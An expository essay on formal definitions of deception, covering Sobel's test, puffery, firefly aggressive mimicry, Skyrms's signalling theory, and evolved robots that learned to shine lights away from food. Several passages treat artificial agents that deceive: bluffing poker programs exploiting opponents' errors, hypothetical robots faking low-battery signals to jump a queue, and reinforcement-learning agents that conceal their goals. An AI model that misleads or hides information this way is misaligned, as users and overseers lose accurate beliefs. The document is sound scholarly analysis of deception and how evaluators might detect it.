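A rational German commander cannot see which kind of opponent built the fake army, and treats the army as evidence of the opponent's type. If most opponents follow simple rules, defending Calais may be the right choice given the odds, even though it loses to a rational opponent who lands in Normandy. This commander is like the poker player who folds the better hand. The feint deceives both rational and simple commanders by Sobel's test, but only the simple ones by Ettinger and Jehiel's.

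### Lies that inform and truths that mislead

Sellers exaggerate their claims, as do referees in letters of recommendation. If readers expect this and discount for it, an inflated letter is a lie by its accepted meaning but leaves them with accurate beliefs. Sobel calls such exaggeration puffery, and it is an example of lying without deceiving.

Puffery can do harm when receivers discount it by the wrong amount. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, who drew on the case of Henry Blodget, a stock analyst who kept recommending a company in public while disparaging it in private emails. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to the receiver, who then chose a number. Receivers did best by choosing the number the sender had seen, while senders wanted them to choose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher, depending on the session.

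Suppose the number is 2 and the sender wants the receiver to choose 3. A sender who expects to be believed reports 3. A receiver who expects this exaggeration subtracts 1 and correctly chooses 2, so the lie doesn't deceive the receiver. But a sender who expects the subtraction reports 4, and the same receiver chooses 3.

When the two sides wanted the same thing, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When senders wanted a choice 2 higher than receivers did, in every equilibrium the messages were uninformative and receivers always chose 3. Real senders exaggerated, but their reports still rose with the true number. Receivers discounted some of the exaggeration but still trusted the reports more than they should have, so they were partly misled.

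A true statement can deceive by leaving something out, since partial disclosure counts as deception under Sobel's test whenever full disclosure was possible. People seem to find this easier than lying. In the *Deceptive Communication* experiment, senders preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth.

A complete truth can also deceive a receiver who expects a lie. Crawford's example comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. His enemy Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick to scare him off, takes that road, and falls into the ambush. Fires on the other road would have been a false signal, but Cao Cao would have correctly inferred from them that the ambush was on the Huarong Road.

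Some people will lie to avoid deceiving others. In *Deception Aversion*, Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo (2025) designed a laboratory game to separate a dislike of lying from a dislike of causing false beliefs. Many participants lied to leave the other player with an accurate belief, and an estimated 30% of participants were deception-averse.

Under Sobel's test, a sender cannot deceive a receiver who ignores the message, because no other message would have left the receiver's belief closer to the truth. The receiver ignores the message in the standard equilibrium of the D-Day game, so a false statement about where the attack will come is a lie but does not deceive the receiver.

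Sobel's test for deception depends only on beliefs, so deception can help the receiver. A doctor may withhold the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient pain, or someone may mislead a friend to prevent the friend from self-harming. The US Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, calls a practice deceptive only if it has a material effect on the consumer, which Sobel would classify under damage.

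With three or more states, deception can help even a receiver who only wants to act on the facts. Suppose a searcher wants to start as close as possible to a treasure at mile 1, and the loss is the square of the distance. One message would leave the searcher's belief split equally between miles 1 and 5, so the best starting point is their average, mile 3. Another leaves a quarter on mile 1, a quarter on mile 5 and half on mile 2, for an average of 2.5. The second message is deceptive by Sobel's test because it halves the probability of the true location and moves belief to a false one, but it also brings the searcher closer to the treasure. Sobel concedes that the definition may allow "too much" deception, and suggests that a version for such settings could consider which states lie near each other.

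The forum post *Formalizing Deception* instead defines deception by the quality of the receiver's decision. An observation is deceptive if someone who knows the truth and shares the receiver's goals would rather the receiver had not seen it. An innocent suspect's truthful admission to being the last person to see the victim alive can therefore count as deceptive, while the same suspect's convincing false alibi does not. One commenter objects that people may reasonably want others not to lie to them even when the lie would improve their beliefs, and this definition gives them no way to express this preference.

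### Poker programs and negotiating agents

Under the belief-manipulation definition, the equilibrium bluff is not deception because the receiver makes no error. Under the false-communication definition, the answer depends on whether the benefit is measured for a single bet or for a betting policy. Betting a weak hand earns no more than checking it, but a policy of betting half of all weak hands raises average winnings from 0.50 to 0.75. Bond and Robinson's definition concerns whether false communication tends to benefit the sender, so it is better to judge the policy, and by that standard the bluff is deception.

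A poker program has to bluff to play well. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) points out, in a discussion of learning programs, that a player who bets only strong hands becomes easy to exploit. In the clairvoyance game, banning deception in Sobel's sense would reduce the program's winnings by a third.

The belief-manipulation definition separates two programs that both bluff. Suppose an opponent thinks that the program bets only one weak hand in twenty. After a bet, this opponent is about 95% sure that the hand is strong, and always folds. A program that sticks to the equilibrium strategy still earns 0.75, so it gains nothing from the mistake, while a program that detects the folding and starts to bet every weak hand earns 1. Only the adaptive program chooses its bets to exploit an erroneous inference. An evaluator could test for this by checking whether a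 program bluffs more against opponents who fold too often, and then asking those opponents how often they think it bluffs.

Bluffing is easier to excuse in poker than in negotiation, partly because poker players know that it is part of the game. *The Moral Poker Face* argues that people in everyday dealings often have no such knowledge. A claim that an experienced buyer discounts may fully deceive a novice. Sobel notes that a "reasonable" receiver could mean a credulous one or a fully rational one, and that whether a claim counts as deceptive depends on which is meant. When a negotiator's claims have no direct effect on payoffs, they also fall outside Sobel's formal definition of a bluff, even if they are deceptive lies. If the buyer knew the truth, the seller's words would change nothing, so the seller would have no reason to prefer one claim to another.

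Someone who sets rules for a negotiating agent can penalize false statements or false beliefs, and the two penalties push the agent toward different reports. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender who wants the receiver's estimate of some quantity to be high. The sender faces a penalty for lying, which grows with the distance between the report and what the language prescribes, and a penalty for deception, which grows with the distance between the receiver's estimate and the sender's own. Even the prescribed report contains noise, because the language is an imperfect measure of the quantity, as grades on a CV are of ability.

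Suppose the sender knows the quantity exactly and the noise varies as much as the quantity does. Bertomeu and Cheynel's equations then give these results:

| Weight on lying | Weight on deception | Average exaggeration | Share of the receiver's uncertainty that the report removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 56% |

A heavier penalty for lying makes the sender stick to the prescribed report, including its noise, while a heavier penalty for deception gives the sender a reason to correct for the noise. The receiver can subtract the extra exaggeration because it is predictable. The lying penalty is easier to enforce because an inspector needs only the messages and a shared standard of meaning, not evidence of what the receiver believed.

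An agent that never exaggerates can also mislead. If sellers usually overstate quality by a tenth, buyers who don't know that this agent doesn't will take its honest score of 110 to mean 100. By Sobel's test the honest score is deceptive, because a score of 121 would have given the buyers the right belief. Neither of the other two definitions counts it as deception, because the score is true and loses the agent money, and the agent did not choose it to exploit the buyers' mistake.

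## A firefly that imitates another species' mating signal

Biologists treat one kind of firefly flash as a standard example of deception, although a flash, unlike a sentence, has no accepted meaning that could make it false. Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* fly at night, flashing in a pattern specific to their species. A receptive female perched in the grass answers after a characteristic delay, and the male goes to her. Predatory females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate this answer and eat the males they catch.

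### Twelve males in half an hour

An earlier naturalist, Barber, had seen *Photuris* females answer courting *Photinus* males and asked whether they were luring a meal. Lloyd (1965), in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, answered the question after three summers of fieldwork. Lloyd searched for *Photinus* females by imitating the males with a pocket flashlight, and on five occasions *Photuris* females answered. One in Virginia replied 5.5 seconds after the flash and one in Illinois after 2.2 seconds, each matching the delay of the local *Photinus* species. At a site in Florida, Lloyd could not attract the local males with any flashlight technique until he copied the reply of a *Photuris* female there, which attracted several.

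Lloyd watched another Florida female for half an hour while she answered twelve passing males, all of which approached her. One flew into a stream, two flew into the grass below her, and eight came within a metre before she stopped answering. The twelfth landed about 7 cm away, and a few flashes later she was holding him and chewing.

In *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (2024), Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues measured how often such hunting works. In a forest in central Mexico, they made 92 observations of *Photuris* females, some probably of the same female on different nights. In 83 of these, the female and at least one *Photinus* male exchanged signals. The more exchanges, the more males came within 5 cm, close enough for an attack. Only nine observations ended in a capture. Lloyd had found capture rates of 4%, 9%, 20% and 54% for another *Photuris*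 species, depending on the prey.

A female that catches a male gets food as well as steroids that she cannot make herself and that protect her and her eggs from predators. In some *Photuris* species, a single female can imitate the females of several prey species, and she changes her reply to suit the male.

The Mexican males were wary of *Photuris* females. They often hovered within a metre of one for minutes, trading flashes without coming closer, whereas they fly directly to females of their own species. Some dropped out of reach as an attack began. This caution is consistent with predator and prey having long evolved in response to each other, but it could also mean that the imitation at this site is poor. *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi*, an earlier paper on the same two species, left open whether these predators mimic their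 prey's signal at all, because nobody had yet compared the flashes quantitatively.

### Why biologists use benefit instead of intention

Nobody knows how to find out whether a firefly intends anything. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, argue that intention doesn't matter for their purposes. They want to know how natural selection makes signals honest or dishonest, and a false alarm call has the same harms and benefits whether or not the caller can form an intention.

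Searcy and Nowicki start from the psychologist Robert Mitchell's definition, in which a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is not the case. By this definition, a bird that mistakes a falling branch for a hawk and gives the alarm has deceived the flock. To exclude such mistakes, Searcy and Nowicki add that the response must benefit the signaller by increasing the share of its genes in later generations. The *Photuris* female meets every condition. The male approaches her flash, which would be appropriate if it meant a receptive *Photinus* female, but it comes from a predator that may benefit by eating him.

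Selection also acts on receivers, so males should stop responding if it harms them more than it helps. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" if receivers do better by using it than by ignoring it. Suppose one answer in three came from a predator, and each predator caught one in twelve of the males she answered, as Lloyd's female did. About one answer in 36 would then lead to a male's death. A male who ignored every answer would be safe from this predator, but would never find a mate by flashing.

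The flash's meaning to the male is harder to settle. Searcy and Nowicki infer a signal's meaning from how the receiver responds and from what usually accompanies the signal. The second kind of evidence can mislead, because in some species most alarm calls are false.

### Skyrms's definition

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in the book *Signals* (2010), wanted a definition that would apply even to bacteria, so it refers only to probabilities and payoffs. Let $t$ be the true state, $P(s)$ the probability of state $s$ before the signal, and $P(s \mid m)$ its probability after signal $m$. The signal carries misinformation if

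$$P(t \mid m) < P(t) \quad \text{or} \quad P(s \mid m) > P(s) \text{ for some } s \neq t$$

Misinformation lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It becomes deception when the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures changes in belief against the prior, but measures benefit and expense against the payoffs if the receiver had known the truth.

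These are not probabilities in anyone's head. They follow from how common each state is and how often senders produce the signal in it.

One of Skyrms's own examples shows how much the definition covers. Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, illustrate it with an imaginary species that has three equally common types of female. Each female signals to a male, who then chooses where to mate. The payoffs are for the female first and the male second:

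| Female's type | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. When the male sees the shared signal, he expects a payoff of 5 on land, 5 in the water and 8 on the beach, so he chooses the beach. This is an equilibrium because every female already gets 10.

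By Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female who sends the shared signal deceives the male. Her signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Skyrms concluded from a modified version of this game that a population could be stable even if every signal in it were deceptive, whereas Kant had argued that universal deception would defeat itself.

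### The empty cup

Fallis and Lewis reply with the example of a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and shows you that the third is empty. Your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the second cup, you now assign a higher probability to a false state, that the ball is under the first, so by Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation. But you have only ruled out an empty cup, and you are closer to the truth than before.

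The shared signal shifts the male's probabilities in exactly the same way. It gives him the true information that the female is not aquatic. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, makes the same objection: "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." Fallis also argues, in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), that signals like these only leave receivers less well informed than they could have been.

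Skyrms's test can also count both a change in probabilities and its reverse as misleading, which a test for moving away from the truth should not do. Suppose the first of three states is true. A move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) counts as misleading because the second state becomes more probable. The move back also counts because the third state becomes more probable.

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy. The logarithmic rule looks only at the probability of the true state. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors for all the states:

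$$B = \sum_s \big(P(s) - x_s\big)^2$$

Here $x_s$ is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others, so a perfect score is 0. Looking under the empty cup improves the score from 0.67 to 0.50. The score also improves under the logarithmic rule.

Even with this repair, deception can occur at equilibrium. Suppose that terrestrial females send signal A seven times in nine and signal B otherwise, that amphibious females do the reverse, and that aquatic females send C. Males choose the beach after either A or B, and no female can do better. When an amphibious female sends A, the probability of her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the probability that she is terrestrial rises to 7/9. The Brier score worsens from 0.67 to 1.21, and Fallis and Lewis count this as deception, although the male would also have chosen the beach if she had sent B.

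### What an adapted male learns

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* uses invented numbers to work through an awkward consequence of the repaired test for the firefly. Each new area a male enters contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing of interest. At first only mates flash, and males come to treat a flash as proof of a mate. Then predators begin to copy the flash. After many generations, males respond to a flash as they should when it could come from either a mate or a predator.

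| | Before any flash | After a flash, when the mimicry is new | After a flash, once males have adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score if a predator is there | 1.06 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

When the mimicry is new, the predator's flash misleads the male by any measure. Once males have adapted, her flash doubles both the probability that a predator is there and the probability that a mate is. Like the empty cup, it rules out one false state, that neither is there, and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged. Skyrms's original test still counts the flash as misinformation because it raises the probability of a mate when none is there, but the repaired test doesn't.

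Fallis and Lewis (2017) accept this result. They agree that the flash seems deceptive but conclude that at equilibrium it is only sneaky. Skyrms had remarked that if the flash means "I am the kind who sends this signal", the predator is telling the truth.

The result depends on how common mates are. Fallis and Lewis write that nothing in their argument depends on which measure of accuracy is right, but the measures can disagree. Suppose the chances are 40% for a mate, 10% for a predator and 50% for nothing. An adapted male who sees a flash now assigns a probability of 80% to a mate and 20% to a predator. If a predator is there, his accuracy improves by the logarithmic rule, since the probability he assigns to the truth has doubled. But the flash still misleads him by the Brier score, which worsens from 1.22 to 1.28 because so much of the probability has moved to a single false state.

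How one divides up the states also matters. A commenter on the forum post imagines a population in which 2% of people are evil and lie about it. Everyone else is truthful, half of them good and half evil. One of the liars tells you, "I'm good." If evil liars are a separate state, your probability for the true state has risen from 2% to about 4%, so the lie has informed you. If the only states are good and evil, your probability for the true state has fallen from 51% to about 4%.

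Whether the firefly's flash is misleading depends on the question used to judge it. In the forum post's example, the predator's flash lowers the probability that no mate is there, which is the correct answer, from 2/3 to 1/3. With only two states, this is misleading by every measure of accuracy. But the flash is informative if the question is whether a predator is there. Another commenter points out that the male comes because the probability of a mate has risen. The predator could have informed him better about herself with almost any other flash, but he would not have come. This seems a good reason to judge the flash by its effect on his belief about a mate.

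### Kingsnakes without coral snakes

Adapted males have accurate expectations, but receivers' expectations can also become outdated. In the Sandhills of North Carolina, harmless scarlet kingsnakes have bright bands like those of the venomous eastern coral snake, which died out there around 1960. *Problems for Predictive Information* (2020) discusses a study by Akcali and Pfennig, who examined kingsnake specimens from the following decades and found that they had come to resemble the missing coral snakes more closely. Neither kingsnakes elsewhere nor similar non-mimicking snakes in the Sandhills had changed in this way.

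Some plain snakes in the area are venomous and no banded snake is, so the bands now lower the probability that a snake is venomous. On Skyrms's account, the bands stopped carrying misinformation once every banded snake was a harmless mimic. They now carry accurate information, although predators still avoid the snakes as if they were dangerous.

One could instead use the probabilities that predators act on, which are out of date. *Problems for Predictive Information* objects that this gives up the idea that signals transfer information. An ancient Greek sailor who believed that storms showed Poseidon's anger would then get information about Poseidon from a storm. This is a serious problem for a theory of information but a less serious one for a definition of deception, because a mimic depends on what its receivers expect, whether or not they are right.

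### Keeping a male ignorant, or telling him something false

Some researchers hold that a signal can deceive without misleading anyone, if it prevents someone from becoming better informed. By this definition, the adapted male is deceived, because he would have known what the predator was if she had flashed as females of her own species do. Her imitation also counts as deception under Sobel's test, which compares a signal with others the sender could have sent.

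This standard also covers cases that few people would call deception. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad. A bird cannot tell them apart, but is right to avoid both. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, classify this as hiding the truth, and warn that if hiding the truth were enough for deception, probably all mimicry would be deceptive. Searcy and Nowicki raise a similar problem about silence. An animal that calls only when it finds more food than it can eat breaks no convention by keeping quiet about smaller finds, even though others would like to hear about them.

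Another solution is to assign the flash a content that can be false even when males correctly allow for predators. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, derive that content from situations in which sender and receiver want the same outcome. A receptive *Photinus* female and a *Photinus* male both gain if he finds her, and in that situation the flash indicates a receptive *Photinus* female. They treat this as the flash's content in every situation, so the flash is false when a predator sends it. Similarly, the meaning of "wolf" does not depend on how often the boy in the fable cries it falsely.

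Their method also works for capuchin monkeys. In field experiments with pieces of banana, low-ranking monkeys sometimes gave the alarm calls used for predators on the ground when there was no predator. Higher-ranking monkeys nearby fled about 40% of the time, and the callers took the food. The call gets its meaning from encounters with real predators, when every monkey wants to escape, so it still means danger when a monkey uses it to get food.

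Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, instead assigns each signal the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which every state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett reply that this equilibrium may be far from actual behaviour. A signal that senders use only in state 3 could then be assigned the meaning "state 2". Their own account, however, assigns no content when sender and receiver never share an interest.

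Fallis and Lewis later gave up the view that the adapted male is not deceived. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they start from the same difficulty, which is that the male correctly learns he has met either a female of his own species or a mimic. But they treat mimicry as a prototype of animal deception that a good theory must include, and they offer a new account of content on which the mimic does mislead its receiver.

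Artiga and Paternotte define deception by the false representation it causes in the receiver. On their view, a trait is deceptive if its function is to cause a false representation, the same one the model would cause, by partly copying the model. The model need not still exist, so the definition covers the Sandhills kingsnakes. It also requires a male firefly to have some inner state that can be true or false. They mean this in a minimal sense that doesn't involve concepts or beliefs, but it is more than Skyrms assumed.

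Godfrey-Smith distinguishes uses of a signal that keep the signaling system going from uses that would undermine it if they became more common, and he calls the second kind deceptive. This definition requires neither false content nor a measure of accuracy. If nearly every answering flash came from a predator, males would do better to ignore them all. Fallis and Lewis object that some misleading signals would not undermine the system. For example, an amphibious female could send signal A every time, and males would still take her to the beach.

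### Two verdicts, and a light on a robot

Bond and Robinson count fireflies among their examples, and the flash clearly tends to benefit the predator. Whether it is a *false* communication depends on what makes a communication false, which they left open. If the flash's content comes from exchanges between *Photinus* females and males, who share an interest in mating, it is false whenever a predator sends it. If falsehood means making the male's probabilities less accurate, the flash is false when the mimicry is new but may stop being false as males adapt. The shared-interest account fits Bond and Robinson's intentions better, because a definition meant for animal mimicry should still cover its standard example after the prey have adapted.

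The belief-manipulation definition requires an erroneous inference, so it cannot apply to the flash once males have fully adapted. An adapted male who dies has made no error, like the poker player who correctly put 73% on a strong hand. When the mimicry is new, males do make the error, but the definition also requires someone to choose the flash in order to exploit that error. A *Photuris* female who changes her reply to suit each male comes closer to choosing than a moss-coloured grasshopper does. But an inherited rule linking each male pattern to a reply would produce the same behaviour, and the field observations do not show that she uses anything more.

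The same questions arise for artificial agents. In a hypothetical example, delivery robots share a charger and show a red light when their batteries are low. In every 100 encounters, a robot shows the light because its battery is low in 10, shows it despite having enough charge in another 10 to jump the queue, and keeps it off in 80. Robots that have always trusted the light are certain that a robot showing it has a low battery. Once they learn how often the light is false, they put the chance at 50%.

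The false light now informs the other robots if an evaluator treats queue-jumping as a separate state, because it raises the probability of queue-jumping from 10% to 50%. But it misleads them if the evaluator considers only whether the battery is low, because it lowers the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 50%. If robots showed the light all the time, the others would learn to ignore it, and it would neither inform nor mislead. A test based only on changes in probability could therefore miss the robots that signal falsely most often.

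To avoid this, the evaluator can establish what the light means from situations in which all the robots have the same goal, such as getting a stranded robot back to the charger. The evaluator also needs to know what the receivers had learned to expect from the light. Like the predators in the Sandhills, robots trained in an honest fleet and then moved to this one would respond to a signal that no longer means what it did where they learned it.

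## Robots that evolved misleading signals about food

The delivery robots with the red light are hypothetical, but simulated robots have evolved misleading lights. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) gave each robot a blue light and selected the robots for finding food, without programming when the light should be on. The lights came to help other robots in three of the four treatments, but in the fourth they drew other robots away from the food.

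### How the robots evolved

Ten robots at a time foraged for a minute in a square arena three metres across. The arena held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc beneath each one. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food or lost a point if it was at the poison. It could also turn on a ring of blue light, which the other robots could see, without losing points.

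A small neural network controlled each robot. Two of its ten inputs registered food and poison, and the other eight registered red and blue light in each of four directions. Each input connected directly to all three outputs, which drove the two tracks and turned the blue light on or off. The strengths of these thirty connections formed the robot's genome and were random in the first generation. To make each new generation, the software selected a fifth of the robots, then combined and mutated their genomes. It repeated this process 500 times.

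A network like this cannot plan, or represent what another robot expects. Floreano and Keller (2010) review such experiments in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* and attribute all the behaviour they describe to selection among simple networks that mutated at random.

The food had room for only eight of the ten robots, and robots there sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that helped others find the food could therefore lose its place. To see when helpful signals would evolve anyway, Floreano and colleagues varied how related the robots in a colony were and whether selection acted on individuals or colonies. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The researchers selected either the best 200 individuals out of 1,000 or every robot in the best 20 colonies out of 100. They evolved 20 separate lines under each combination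 and compared them with lines of robots whose blue lights did not work.

| Robots in a colony | Selection among | Score compared with robots without lights | What the lights did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Higher | Marked the food in 12 lines and the poison in 8 |
| Clones | Individuals | Higher | Marked the food in some lines and the poison in others |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Higher | Marked the food in some lines and the poison in others |
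| Unrelated | Individuals | Lower | Tended to shine far from the food in all 20 lines |

When clones competed as colonies, robots approached blue light in all 12 lines that marked the food, and avoided it in 7 of the 8 that marked the poison. The lines that marked the food had a higher average score, 260 against 197. But no line switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have destroyed the communication.

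Unrelated robots under individual selection shone their lights away from the food, yet surprisingly, robots in 17 of the 20 lines still approached the lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this happened in two stages. At first robots flashed at random, but as they got better at finding food and staying there, more of the flashing took place near it. Robots that approached blue light therefore found food sooner, and the attraction spread. A light far from the food could then draw competitors away. Attraction also evolved when robots could only flash at random, which supports the first stage. In the last 200 generations the attraction weakened, as expected if the light had become a poorer guide to food.

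### Lights that go out at the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed unrelated robots under individual selection from one generation to the next. They wanted to know how well blue light pointed to the food. At each moment they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue light in them. If $p_q$ is the share of the time that the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$, the information in the light is

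$$I = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q$$

Here $H_{\max}$ is the value of $H$ when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The index is 0 if blue light provides no information about the food's direction and 1 if it predicts the direction perfectly. For example, the index is 0.12 if the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

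In one version of the experiment, the lights always flashed at random, and robots were consistently attracted to blue light after generation 9. In the other version, how the robots used their lights could evolve. Information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and fell steeply over the next thirty generations because robots lit up less, especially near the food. After generation 52, they were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

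But the information never fell to zero. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. A robot that shines at the food attracts a crowd only if others respond to blue light. As the light becomes less informative, they respond less, so shining does less harm. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never shone at the food, but 11.2% shone there more than half the time. The direct evidence for this explanation is modest, since the link between the robots' response and the strength of selection was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 lines.

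Crowding at the food also kept the light somewhat informative. Suppose that eight robots are at the food and each shines 12% of the time, about the average that Mitri and colleagues measured, while the other two are elsewhere and shine half the time. On average, about one light is then on at the food and one elsewhere, so a robot that heads for a light has roughly an even chance of reaching food. That is far better than heading for a random spot, because the disc under the food covers only 2.4% of the floor. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate, robots shone a third less at the food but gathered there more densely, and the light remained as informative as before.

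### Showing the false and hiding the true

The military strategists Bell and Whaley divide deception into "showing the false" and "hiding the true". Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, use this distinction to design agents that conceal their goals. In their example, a driver with three possible destinations hides the true one, without pointing to a false one, by taking a route that makes some progress towards all three.

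A robot that turns its light off at the food and on elsewhere both hides the food's location and signals food where there is none. The 2007 paper emphasizes the false signal and calls the behaviour deceptive signalling, while the 2009 paper emphasizes the hiding and calls it information suppression.

As with the firefly's flash, opinions differ on whether concealment alone is deception. Fallis and Lewis call it keeping someone in the dark, whereas Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, count it as deception provided that the behaviour has the function of keeping the information from someone. Artiga and Paternotte later required false content, which concealment need not produce.

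Whether going dark at the food misleads other robots depends largely on what they have evolved to expect. A robot's camera registers only red and blue light, so it cannot detect a dark robot, but it can detect that there is no blue light in some direction. As long as blue light still tends to mark the food, its absence is evidence against food in that direction. Going dark at the food is then also misleading, because it makes the true location seem less likely. If no robot ever shone, darkness would carry no information, so it would leave the others ignorant without misleading them.

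### What the benefit condition is for

Searcy and Nowicki exclude mistaken signals by requiring that deception benefit the sender. Fallis and Lewis explain that this could work because some process, such as natural selection, reinforces a misleading signal that benefits its sender. Harm to the receiver doesn't help explain why the signal recurs, so Fallis and Lewis leave it out of the definition.

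Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's full-knowledge baseline, the sender's payoff if the receiver had known the truth, does not reliably exclude accidents. Their example is a second game with the imaginary species whose females signal their type to males, this time with only two types, equally common. The payoffs are for the female first and the male second:

| Female's type | On land | In the water | On the beach |
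|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

The females use three signals, and each male responds in the way that is best for him on average:

| Signal | Sent by terrestrial females | Sent by amphibious females | Male's probability of "terrestrial" | Male's choice | Payoff to an amphibious female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 of the time | 3/8 of the time | 2/3 | Land | 4 |
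| B | Never | 3/8 of the time | 0 | Water | 0 |
| C | 1/4 of the time | 1/4 of the time | 1/2 | Beach | 12 |

An amphibious female who sends A deceives the male by Skyrms's test. The signal lowers his probability for her true type from 1/2 to 1/3, so it is misleading by any measure. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, and she would have got 0 instead of 4, while he would have got 10 instead of 0.

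But A is a poor choice for her. Her average payoff over the three signals is

$$\tfrac{3}{8}\times 4 + \tfrac{3}{8}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 12 = 4.5$$

In the standard model of evolution that Skyrms uses, a behaviour spreads when its payoff is above average and declines when its payoff is below average. Signal A has a payoff of 4, so selection removes it. Amphibious females do best with C, which doesn't mislead the male because both types send it equally often. Fallis and Lewis conclude that A may be only an accident, although it passes Skyrms's test.

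They say "may" because whether A is deception depends on what the females did before. The females' whole strategy earns 8.25 on average across both types, compared with 6 for revealing their type every time and 12 for always sending the same signal. If they used to reveal their type every time, they had a reason to adopt the present strategy, and A could be deception. If they used to send the same signal every time, switching was a mistake.

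The answer can change even when the same female sends the same signal with the same effect. Suppose that both types send C only a tenth of the time, and that amphibious females divide the rest equally between A and B. The males' best responses stay the same, but the amphibious females' average payoff is now 3. Signal A has a higher payoff than that, so it spreads until C becomes common enough to push the average above 4. A definition that relies on reinforcement therefore must specify a time period as well as a signal.

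### Does the false light benefit the robot?

The full-knowledge baseline is just as easy to satisfy in the robots' arena. If every robot knew where the food was, all ten would head for it and compete for eight places. A robot that shines its light away from the food avoids at least some of that competition, but so does a robot that never shines its light. The comparison therefore does not explain why a robot would shine its light away from the food rather than keep it off.

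The figures leave open whether selection favored the false lights. In the 2009 experiment, shining became rarer over the generations, and it declined most at the food. Selection clearly worked against shining there, but the lights elsewhere may be partly left over from the random flashing with which every line began. Luring rivals away also helps any robot already at the food, whether or not that robot shines. An experiment could test this by mixing robots that never shine with robots that shine only away from the food and comparing their scores. If they scored the same, selection would explain why robots stopped shining at the food, but the false lights would be an accident.

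Whether a robot benefits from its signals also depends on the baseline. Unrelated robots under individual selection scored lower with working lights than without them, so the average robot would have been better off if no robot had a light. A robot can benefit from its signals only relative to rivals in the same population that signal differently. Selection favors robots that outscore their rivals, even if every robot scores lower than it would have without lights.

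### Three alternatives to Skyrms's test

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, defines deception relative to a population of senders. Receivers know what a signal indicates on average across senders. A sender misuses the signal by departing from that average in a way that makes the receiver give the true state a lower probability, and some false state a higher one, than they would if they knew this sender's habits. For example, when most people who say "I am innocent" are innocent, a guilty person who says it is misusing the words. Misuse is deception if it also benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers also know only averages, but theirs are over situations rather than senders.

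On this account, whether a robot deceives depends on what the others do. In an early generation, a robot that stays dark at the food departs from the norm. By the end, most robots never shine there, so a dark robot is typical, although it hides the same food from the same kind of rival. Fallis and Lewis object that a signal can mislead even when every sender uses it in the same way. They also describe a sender who misuses a signal without misleading anyone. Suppose three states are equally likely, and receivers who get a signal assign them probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, based on how senders usually use it. One unusual sender never sends it in the third state, so receivers should assign 1/2, 1/2 and 0 when it comes from this sender. If the first state is true, receivers give it a probability of 2/5 instead of 1/2, but the signal has still brought them closer to the truth, since they started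 at 1/3.

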